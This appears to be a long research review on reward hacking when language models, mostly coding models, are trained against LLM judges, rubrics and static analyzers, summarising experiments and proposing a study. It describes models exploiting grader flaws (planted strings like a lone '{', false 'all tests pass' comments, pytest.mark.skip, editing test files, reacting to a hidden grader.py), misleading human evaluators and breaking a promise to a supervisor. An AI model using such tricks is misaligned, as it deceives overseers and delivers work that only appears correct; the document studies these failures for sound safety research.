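Overoptimisation curves show how far training can go before quality falls, but not which of the grader's mistakes cause the fall. A grader can make many kinds of mistake, and the model may learn to exploit only one or two of them. Reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour only after the policy has produced it and the grader has rewarded it. A judge might accept any patch that contains the word "certified", but if the policy never writes that word, the mistake has no effect on training.

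### Exposure: how often a mistake earns a reward

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used this idea to predict, before training, which mistake a policy would exploit first. For each kind of bad output they measured the *propensity* p, which is the share of the starting policy's outputs that are of this kind, and the judge's false-positive rate on it. If the policy writes N outputs per training step, the average number that earn an undeserved reward is the *exposure*:

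$$ \text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{false-positive rate} $$

The task was mathematics, not code. A judge compared the policy's answer with the correct one, but some judges also accepted worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or "Thought process:". The researchers studied 14 such patterns. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never wrote them unprompted (19 times in about 175,000 answers), so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these shares between runs so that a pattern's share did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

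They then did 36 training runs with seven judges, each run lasting 300 steps of 256 answers. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of these runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in only six, and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, that pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests.

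Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to which judge a policy will exploit, as one pair of judges shows. R1-Distill-Verifier, a model fine-tuned for checking answers, correctly judged 97.9% of the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for its base model. But the verifier accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the base model did so on 13%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the verifier in all three runs and the base model in one of three.

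Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. The fitted relationship between the step t at which it began and the exposure x was

$$ \ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln x $$

so an exposure of 2 corresponds to about 138 steps and an exposure of 4 to about 67. A likely reason is that a pattern needs a fairly constant number of rewards before it spreads. The patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time exploitation began.

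### Predictions made in advance, and later takeovers

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before starting them. Six of these runs had only two planted patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors. In one of the six, the policy wrote in 2.1% of its answers that its "advanced algorithm" had confirmed the result, and the judge accepted this 61% of the time. In 0.6% of its answers, the policy merely asserted that some theorems would prove it correct, and the judge accepted this 90% of the time. Exposure was 3.3 for the algorithm claim and 1.35 for the theorem claim. The policy exploited the algorithm claim first, at step 60, within the predicted range of 44 to 153. In all six runs, the predictions based on exposure were correct about both the first pattern exploited and the window of steps.

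In the other four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, as a developer might patch a known flaw. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited in the original run delayed exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, because the policy found another one.

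Exposure predicts only the first pattern, because it describes the policy before training. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern later replaced the first. The training algorithm rewards an answer for doing better than the policy's other answers to the same problem. Once the algorithm claim appears in most answers, the average acceptance rate approaches 61%, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. The false-positive rate therefore matters more later in training, provided the policy still produces the pattern. In one run the theorem claim had already disappeared from the policy's answers, and the algorithm claim remained.

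### Why hard tasks make exploitation likelier

Lyu and colleagues trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that compares several attempts at one task. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and the judge accepts a share q of them, giving 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. The average reward is q, and the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1−q)/7). GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training reinforces the attempt. For an accepted attempt it is

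$$ A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}} $$

| Attempts accepted out of 8 | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −1.6 |

If a task is so hard that seven of eight attempts fail and the other uses a trick that gets it past the judge, training reinforces that trick about five times as strongly as it would on a task where the judge accepts six of eight attempts.

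The experiment's hard problems were ones the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and its easy problems were ones it had solved five to seven times. The policy exploited planted patterns in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy problems. The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both. But early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of all answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, so an accepted pattern had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems. The two sets of problems also came partly from different sources, which may have contributed to the result.

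Rejected attempts matter too. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the pattern's average advantage is approximately

$$ \sqrt{\tfrac{7}{8}}\;\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} $$

For a pattern with a false-positive rate of 61%, this is about 0.9 when q is 21%, but slightly negative when q is 64%. On easy problems the policy does better by answering properly, so training makes the pattern rarer. The same effect explains the one wrong prediction among the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so using the pattern gained the policy almost nothing.

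On hard tasks, a policy also gives more wrong answers that a grader could mistake for right ones. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes models trained on arithmetic word problems with their own judgement as the reward, without reference answers and with their reasoning suppressed to keep accuracy low. The share of answers the judge passed rose from about 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which was about 80% here and would be 5% for a model that was right 95% of the time.

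Leaving hard tasks out of training could reduce this exploitation, but it would also remove correct answers to those tasks, which have the same large advantage as tricks the grader accepts.

### The same reasoning applied to code

Here is an invented example. A policy writes 256 patches per training step for difficult bug reports, and an LLM judge accepts 20% of its patches overall. Three kinds of bad patch sometimes fool the judge:

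| Bad patch | Share of patches | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silently discards every error | 6% | 45% | 6.9 |
| Handles only the input named in the bug report | 2% | 70% | 3.6 |
| Falsely states in a comment that all tests pass | 0.1% | 95% | 0.2 |

False comments fool the judge most often, but the policy hardly ever writes them, so fixing only that weakness would change very little. Exposure predicts that the policy will start by discarding errors. If most of its patches eventually do this, average acceptance will approach 45%, and patches that handle only the reported input could then become more common.

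The propensities can change even if the judge stays the same. If the developer fine-tuned the policy on another model's patches and the policy then wrote the false comment 4% of the time, the comment's exposure would rise to 9.7, the highest of the three. Task difficulty also affects which mistakes training encourages. On easy tasks where the judge accepted 65% of patches, a patch that discarded errors would do worse than average, so training would discourage it.

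A planted string such as "{" can earn a reward on any maths problem, whereas a particular wrong program usually passes on only one coding task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this second kind of mistake, with a fixed set of tests as the grader instead of a learned model. Zhang trained small coding models on 250 short Python tasks, each with about three tests. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the starting model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. This count measures exposure, or how often the starting model writes a wrong program that the grader accepts. It predicted which tasks would give undeserved rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

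The share of undeserved rewards did not grow over 400 steps. After training, the main model scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks than one trained with the larger set of tests. Zhang concludes that training probably selected errors the model already made and did not teach it new ways to exploit the tests. One possible reason is that learning a wrong solution to one task does not help on the next. A habit that fools a judge on every task, such as writing code that discards errors, would not have this limitation. The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training.

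### Hacking in rubric-based training

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. To isolate them, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added known biases one at a time. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise, or a certain layout. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general instructions and on health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and training data.

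How quickly hacking emerged depended on whether the feature already accompanied good work. The researchers compared the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
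| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

On both tasks, hacking began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. If a feature tends to appear in good responses, training towards good responses also raises the policy's propensity to produce it, so the policy receives the bonus more often. A coding model might write longer comments at first because its better patches have them, and then keep lengthening them because the judge gives long comments higher scores. Six runs with one small model are limited evidence for this explanation, although the order was the same with larger and smaller bonuses.

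The habit then spread more slowly when the feature was harder to produce. Most features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps, but the layout took longer. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for the layout directly, it succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Self-praise did the most damage on health questions. The model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

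In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that rubric judges already make. They trained models on medical and science questions and had a panel of three stronger models check the judge's decisions. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited 10% of all medical criteria. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of new credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

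Both judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions. They credited responses that met only part of a criterion, assumed a response said something it hadn't, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Judges can make similar errors when they apply rubrics to code. For example, a judge might credit a patch that logs attempts to enter negative quantities but doesn't reject them, when the criterion requires both.

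Using a stronger judge does not fix a bad rubric. Models that assessed responses without a rubric preferred those from the untrained policy, even when the trained policy was trained with the stronger judge. The trained policy covered more of the requested points, but its responses had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### What sets the pace: the judge or the gap

Because coding models improve quickly, developers may have to train a new model against a less capable judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe this as the situation in which hacking is worst. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge's reward kept rising while the trained model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. Hacking started sooner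 with an even weaker judge. But that judge was both less capable overall and further behind the model being trained, so the comparison cannot show which difference made hacking start sooner.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by training two small policies on school arithmetic problems with eight different judges, in 12 combinations. The judges did not see the correct answers. Wang measured a judge's capability by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random correct solution a higher score than a random wrong one. The capability gap was

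$$ \text{gap} = \ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}} $$

where accuracy is the share of problems the policy solves before training. If the gap set the pace, a judge far ahead of its policy should hold out longer. In the clearest comparison it did not:

| | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 1.5B policy, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's AUC | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Policy's accuracy | 33% | 61% |
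| Capability gap | 2.40 | 1.49 |
| Steps until the policy fooled the judge | 26 | 90 |
| Eventual depth of hacking | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The 3B judge was further ahead of its policy, but the policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner. A judge counts as fooled once its false-positive rate has risen by half of the largest rise possible. The 3B judge's rate also rose by a larger fraction of that maximum.

Across the 12 combinations, depth correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC, so policies exploited better judges less. The figures for speed were too uncertain to favour either explanation, and even for depth a formal comparison could not rule out the gap as the explanation. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did, so Wang's results hardly test the situation Kenton and colleagues describe.

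Mahmoud and colleagues got similar results with larger policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. At all three sizes, about 39% of new credits were wrong at first, and the share rose by roughly 25 percentage points. These results and the 2022 scaling-laws experiment, in which a larger policy did not exploit the grader more, fit the view that the judge's weaknesses matter most. A judge's size alone does not make it robust. With the 0.5B policy, the depth of hacking was 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 for three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different developers.

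The wrong answers that the judges accepted in Wang's study contained ordinary mistakes, not strange strings. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A comparable mistake in a patch would be one wrong boundary condition. The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy rose by no more than four percentage points for any combination of policy and judge. When correct answers earned the reward instead, the 1.5B policy improved by 5.4 points, so it could have learned more than it did with the judges. The 0.5B policy did not clearly improve under either reward.

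### A rewarded habit or a policy that reasons about the grader

A policy can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes without knowing that a grader exists. A coding model might learn to add `pytest.mark.skip`, which makes pytest skip a test, because rewards followed when it did so. A *reward-seeking* policy, by contrast, acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, notes that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. A model can cheat out of habit, and a reward-seeking model can behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour.

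When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one may write identical code. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents to change what each believed. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. If the first copy then writes many more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader over the user. The documents described what graders and users prefer but not how any model behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate.

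Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly on average. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

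The method also gave higher readings for known reward hackers. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated by editing test files. Its two copies differed in their use of comprehensions by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 points to 15.

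The trend over training comes from a single run and mostly short programming tasks, and it was weaker in some tests. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend. The researchers tested checkpoints without safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released.

Reward-seeking would make exposure harder to measure. A habit becomes more common as it is rewarded, so developers can get some warning by sampling the starting policy. A reward-seeking policy, however, can change its behaviour as soon as it learns something new about the grader. In one case that Højmark and colleagues picked out, a model added an irrelevant string-parsing pattern to its code because a hidden file in its workspace, grader.py, checked for it. A developer who had sampled the same model without that file would probably have measured an exposure close to zero.

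## What happens when coding models are trained against quality graders

Researchers have trained coding models on quality scores from two kinds of grader. A *fixed analyzer* applies rules that people wrote, such as a limit on function complexity, and always gives the same code the same score. A *learned grader* gets its standards from examples. Most training experiments on code quality used fixed analyzers, so they are only indirect evidence about learned graders, but they can still show whether code improves by any other measure as its quality score rises.

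### An improvement that people could see

Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, built a fixed quality score for Python from existing tools and some checks of their own. The tools include Pylint, which checks style and structure, and Bandit, which looks for insecure code. Each finding has a weight that depends on its severity s, from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical problem. If N_s is the number of findings at severity s and w_s their weight, the score is

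$$ r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_s w_s N_s} $$

Code with no findings scores 1, and a single medium-severity finding, with a weight of 2.5, lowers the score to 0.29. The total reward for an attempt was

$$ r = 0.2\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{tests}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{quality}} $$

where the first term rewards a single well-formed block of code, the second is the share of tests passed, and the third is the library's average quality score. The researchers trained three small models on 200 synthetic Python problems, using GRPO. They also trained a control copy of each model without the quality term.

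| Model | Quality score: control | Quality score: with quality reward | Tests passed: control | Tests passed: with quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.77 | 0.88 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

The quality scores come from the analyzer that supplied the reward, so their rise shows only that the models learned to score well on it. To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order and without naming the model, and asked which had higher quality. The raters chose the solution from the model trained with the quality reward in 78.6% of 159 pairs. In one published pair, that model's solution left out an unused import, added type hints, and handled an empty list at the start of the function.

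The models trained with the quality reward wrote shorter code on average, so a preference for longer code does not explain the raters' choices. Some raters may have picked a solution because it worked. They compared only Qwen's solutions, and Qwen passed 12 percentage points more tests with the quality reward than without it. The raters also judged short, self-contained programs, which is much easier than judging how a change will affect a large project.

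The paper's conclusion reports no loss of correctness, but OLMo's pass rate fell by almost nine points. The reward is weighted so that a high quality score can make up for failed tests. A well-formatted program that fails every test but has no quality findings earns 0.7, as much as a program that passes every test with a quality score of 0.4. Writing tidy code may be easier for a weak model than solving the problem.

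### When the policy earns most by writing nothing

An analyzer that subtracts points for each finding gives an empty file a perfect score. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies published between July 2021 and October 2026, describes several cases in which models learned to exploit this during training. In the work on REAL, a method that rewards secure and maintainable code, a model rewarded only for quality wrote empty code or comments. The PurpCode paper, which covers training for security, reports that with a pass-or-fail reward "models learn that generating no code is always 'secure'". In another study, penalties from an analyzer led small models to write shorter answers.

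All the reinforcement learning methods in the review that avoided this collapse also rewarded correctness, but that still leaves some incentive to write bad code. For example, a program with a special case for each test would pass them all but be hard to maintain.

A learned grader won't necessarily give an empty file full marks, but its score is hard to predict because its training data probably included few empty files. Learned graders may also push models toward longer code. The review cites work on chat models in which a reward for length alone reproduced most of the gains from training on human feedback. Length also affects comment density and complexity measures, and the review found no study of code that controlled for it.

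Researchers also measured many of their reported gains with the same tool they used in training. REAL used fixed program analysis in its reward, including a type checker to measure maintainability, and then used the same detectors to evaluate the result. CodeUltraFeedback used a learned judge for both steps. GPT-3.5 rated answers from 14 models to create the training data, and then rated the trained model, CodeLlama-7B, at 7.08, almost level with GPT-3.5-Turbo's own 7.18. When GPT-4-Turbo did the rating, the researchers described the effects as "more mitigated". However, the share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 37.9% to 43.1%, so training had improved more than its ratings from GPT-3.5.

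Human reviewers may reject much of the code that passes an automated analyzer. In one user study described in the review, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL, a widely used analyzer. Few studies would detect this problem. Of the 124 studies of training methods in the review, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured any part of quality that the method did not target.

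Efficiency is the part of quality that a computer can measure most directly, and training for it has produced some of the more convincing results. In one study, 36.6% of the correct programs from a model trained only for correctness were slow, compared with 15.0% from a model also rewarded for speed. But running times are noisy. The review cites 12% variation between runs of the same program, compared with 0.03% when researchers counted processor instructions instead. One team warned that small errors of this kind can "make RL fail". After calibrating its test environment, the team raised the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's programs that met a strict standard for both speed and correctness from 18.0% to 31.3%.

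### Comparing training with simply sampling more

A method that calls a model several times should do better than a single attempt even if the method itself adds nothing, so *Beyond Passing Tests* re-ran ten techniques with equal numbers of model calls. The baseline was best-of-n with a fixed ranker, which discarded programs that failed the tests in the prompt and then chose the one with the lowest weighted count of findings from the tools Pylint, Bandit and Safety.

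One of the ten techniques was an *analyzer loop*, in which the model writes a program, receives up to three findings from the same tools, and revises its code. The loop keeps a revision only if it still passes the public tests and has fewer findings. This doesn't train the model, but it optimises against a fixed analyzer much as training would.

The table compares one attempt, best-of-four, and the analyzer loop with a budget of four calls. A different analyzer, SonarQube, counted maintainability issues, but it also included reports from the tools used in the loop. A separate learned judge, Claude Opus 5.5, rated readability and maintainability from 1 to 5, with an adjustment for length.

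| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines: one attempt | Best-of-four | Analyzer loop | Judge's rating: one attempt | Best-of-four | Analyzer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

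The loop left about half as many issues as best-of-four, which samples four programs and ranks them, but the judge rated the loop's code lower on all four models. The judge did prefer the loop's code to a single attempt on three of the four. The loop therefore usually improved the code, but by much less than one would expect from the issue counts, and best-of-four would have been a better use of the same calls. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also rated the loop's code significantly below best-of-four on three of the models. Human raters scored it 0.14 points below best-of-four, which is within the margin of error of 0.26.

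Across 440 programs from the experiment, the issue count had a rank correlation of −0.81 with human ratings of readability and maintainability, so people usually rated programs with fewer issues higher. Part of that correlation may reflect differences between the four models, but the loop's results still fit the pattern of extremal Goodhart.

Another technique trained the two Gemma models by reinforcement learning, using GRPO. It gave a reward for passing the tests with no analyzer findings, so an empty program could not earn the reward. The comparison again used best-of-four, for both the trained model and the original.

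| | Gemma 4 31B: original | Gemma 4 31B: trained | Gemma 4 26B: original | Gemma 4 26B: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Judge's rating | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| Programs both working and secure (CWEval) | 55.4% | 56.2% | 50.4% | 53.2% |

Training removed about a third of the remaining issues. The judge's rating improved significantly only for the smaller model. Neither model's results changed significantly on CWEval, which runs security tests on the programs and uses no analyzer. With scores pooled across the models, human raters scored the trained models' code 0.07 points higher, well within the margin of error.

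The 78.6% preference that Robeyns and Aitchison found comes from a different comparison, so it does not necessarily conflict with these results. Their raters compared single solutions from two trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model. Here, the reference model is stronger, and best-of-four selection has already used the analyzer to discard its untidiest programs. Training may bring a real improvement over a single attempt, much of which a developer could also get by ranking a few samples. However, a trained model needs only one call each time.

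The effect on correctness is less clear. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems, the trained 31B model scored 7.7 points below a single attempt by the original, while the trained 26B model scored 3.7 points above. On programming contests held after the models' training data ended, neither model's score changed significantly. HumanEval+ is old enough that its problems have probably leaked into training data, and the larger model already scored 96%, so it had little room to improve. With best-of-n, the share of chosen programs that passed HumanEval+'s hidden tests fell for both Gemma models as n grew, even though the ranker discarded programs that failed the public tests.

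The study also applied 66 published techniques, including ten training methods, to Gemma 4 31B. Seven of the ten training methods beat a single attempt on everything they targeted. Only three did so against the better of two samples, and none did against best-of-n with about four calls. Among the 29 techniques that aimed at security, which were not limited to training methods, 23 triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only six produced more programs that both worked and resisted attack.

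The experiments mostly used short Python tasks, and the human ratings came from the paper's single author and the author's colleagues. The maintainability measures covered every program, including those that did not work, so a technique could score better by producing short programs that failed. If this affected the results for the analyzer loop and the trained models, it would have made them look better than they were.

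### Judges that read a web page and judges that operate it

The clearest experiment on using learned graders of code as training rewards involves web pages, whose quality can't be measured by tests alone. *The Verification Horizon*, by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, compares three LLM judges as rewards for reinforcement learning. Two static judges scored fixed screenshots and source code. The third, an interactive judge, also received a record of what happened when a program used the page.

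The policies trained against static judges wrote longer and longer CSS (which controls a page's appearance) and JavaScript (which controls its behaviour). The extra code raised their scores, which the Qwen team regards as reward hacking. The policy trained against the interactive judge kept its code length stable and scored higher on test tasks.

The interactive judge works in three stages. First, a model receives the task, a list of criteria and a description of the page's controls. It then plans all the actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or pressing a key, in one go. Next, a program carries out these actions in a real browser and records the screen and any changes to the page. Finally, a judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the criteria.

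Suppose a shopping page has an elaborate script for removing items from the basket, but the script is attached to the wrong button. A static judge receives 60 lines of plausible code and a screenshot of a well-designed basket, and may give full credit. The interactive judge receives the code too, along with evidence that the item stayed in the basket after somebody clicked "Remove". Long code could in principle still raise this judge's score, but the judge can compare the code with what the page did.

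Higher scores on new tasks do not rule out overoptimisation, so the training curves alone cannot prove that the pages improved. The Qwen team also used people to check the interactive judge, but with a milder form of training. A model wrote four pages for each task, the judge chose the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on the chosen pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Choosing the best of four applies only about 0.64 nats of optimisation by the earlier formula, so the result doesn't show how reliable the judge would remain during a long run of reinforcement learning. The team did not report the same human check for a static judge, so the gain may come more from selection in general than from the judge's ability to operate the page.

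The score on an automated benchmark also rose, from 1509 to 1545 on a scale like chess ratings. This is weaker evidence because the benchmark appears to use the same interactive judge. When the team repeated parts of the scoring process on unchanged models, their ratings moved by up to 30 points. Giving the action planner the list of criteria raised two models' average ratings by about 15 points, although the pages they had written were the same. The score therefore depends partly on which buttons the planner presses, and a fault behind a button it never presses will not lower the score.

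Testing a page by using it also doesn't show how hard its code will be to change. A page can respond correctly to every click even if its CSS repeats the same rule 40 times. The interactive judge removed an incentive to write longer code, which probably helps maintainability, but the experiment did not measure it.

### Why a judge can rank models well and single pages badly

Before using its static judge in training, the Qwen team tested it against people on 671 web tasks, with eight models and about 26 criteria per task. One version of the judge ranked the models by overall score with a correlation of 0.81 to the human ranking, and another version reached 0.905. On 15,698 comparisons of individual pages, the same judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, and the version that ranked the models better did worse. Guessing between two pages would be right half the time, so the comparisons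 probably also allowed ties.

Both results can be true because errors on single pages cancel in an average. Suppose one model writes the better page on 75% of tasks, and a judge picks the better page 60% of the time, with no ties. The judge will prefer that model on

$$ 0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.55 $$

or 55% of tasks. Over 671 independent tasks, the chance that the better model comes out ahead is more than 99%, even though the judge is wrong on two pages in five.

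Reinforcement learning uses scores for individual pages to compare several attempts at the same task by the same policy. These attempts are usually more alike than pages by different models, so they are harder to tell apart. Random scoring errors largely cancel out over many updates, but a consistent bias toward longer code does not. A rank correlation over eight models can hide this bias, particularly if the better models also write longer pages.

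Stricter instructions lowered the judge's scores without changing the order of the models, and different versions of the judge produced very similar rankings. The ranking is therefore stable, but all the versions could still be biased toward long code.

### Training that raised approval of wrong programs

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on rewards that stand in for human approval. Models answered questions about long stories and wrote programs, and people had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. After training, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were correct but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong programs rose by 18.3%.

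Despite what the paper's title suggests, the programming reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, whereas the story questions used learned reward models. No person or learned grader scored the programs during training, so the policy could not have learned to persuade its evaluators from their reactions. Training it to pass two easy tests still produced programs that fooled people more often.

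One likely reason is that a person with a few minutes checks roughly the same things as two easy tests, so a program that works on simple inputs but fails on difficult ones passes both checks. The trained models' programs were also denser and more complex, which would make them harder to check. The result is therefore better evidence about weak tests than about learned graders, although a learned grader that accepts programs for the same superficial reasons could have a similar effect.

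Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the effect reported in the original paper may come from major bugs. On the story questions, the original code did not give the reward model the story at all, and it cut the policy's copy so short that the policy could usually only guess the answer and then argue well for its guess.

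They tried to replicate one of the story experiments, this time giving both models the full text, using a newer policy model, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward. When they put the missing-text problems back and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original decline. The replication covered only one setting and did not repeat the human evaluation.

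Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming models. They found that the original code also cut about 30% of the problem descriptions short, so the model sometimes had to write a program from an incomplete description. They thought this could explain some of the effect, but said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it.

Wen and colleagues replied that many training systems shorten text in this way. They had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long document. They still maintained that the models had learned to mislead without anyone intending it. The dispute is partly about what counts as a realistic training set-up. For programming, there is still no replication, successful or failed.

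### The experiment that nobody has reported

The experiments so far leave out the most important case for replacing reviewers, which is training on a learned grader of maintainability and then checking the result independently. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no well-documented study that did this, although it counts five that used a reward model while training for readability or maintainability.

In one test cited in a review, an LLM judge's readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 on Java code and 0.02 on Python. An older statistical model reached 0.31 on the Java code. Training a model against such a judge on Python would do almost nothing to favor code that people find readable.

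Such a study could use graders like the Themis reward models from Paul and colleagues. These range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and output a single score for any combination of five criteria: correctness, running time, memory use, security, and readability with maintainability. The user states the criteria in words in the input.

Learned graders' accuracy on existing files does not show how accurate they would remain if a coding model were trained against them. The model might learn to imitate features common in tidied-up files, such as shorter functions or more comments, without making its code easier to change.

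Researchers could train one copy of a coding model on tests alone and another on tests together with Themis's maintainability score. In a third condition, they could sample several programs from the first copy and keep the one Themis scores highest, to separate the effect of training from that of selection. Maintainers could then compare programs of roughly equal length without knowing which model wrote them. If their choices are independent, about 200 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60%.

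Maintainers might overlook the same flaws as Themis, since it was trained largely on changes that people like them had merged. The researchers could therefore ask a separate group of programmers to extend the code several weeks later, and measure how long the work takes and how many existing features it breaks.

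## When the grader scores the review instead of the code

Developers also train and compare models that review code, which requires estimating how good a comment is. The text alone can't show whether a comment is true or important, and whether it improves the code depends on what somebody does after reading it.

Developers mostly estimate the quality of a review comment in four ways. They can ask paid raters which of several comments is best, count the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from programmers who receive the comments, check whether the author then changed the code, or measure how closely a comment matches one that a human reviewer wrote about the same change.

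All four can make a review look better or worse than it is. The table gives invented comments on the payment function from earlier, which retries after a timeout and can charge a customer twice.

| Estimate | Scores well, leaves the code no better | Scores badly, but matters |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preference | "Critical: this makes four attempts, not three", with a long, confident and false explanation | "Double charge if the reply is lost", which a rater who doesn't know payment systems can't check |
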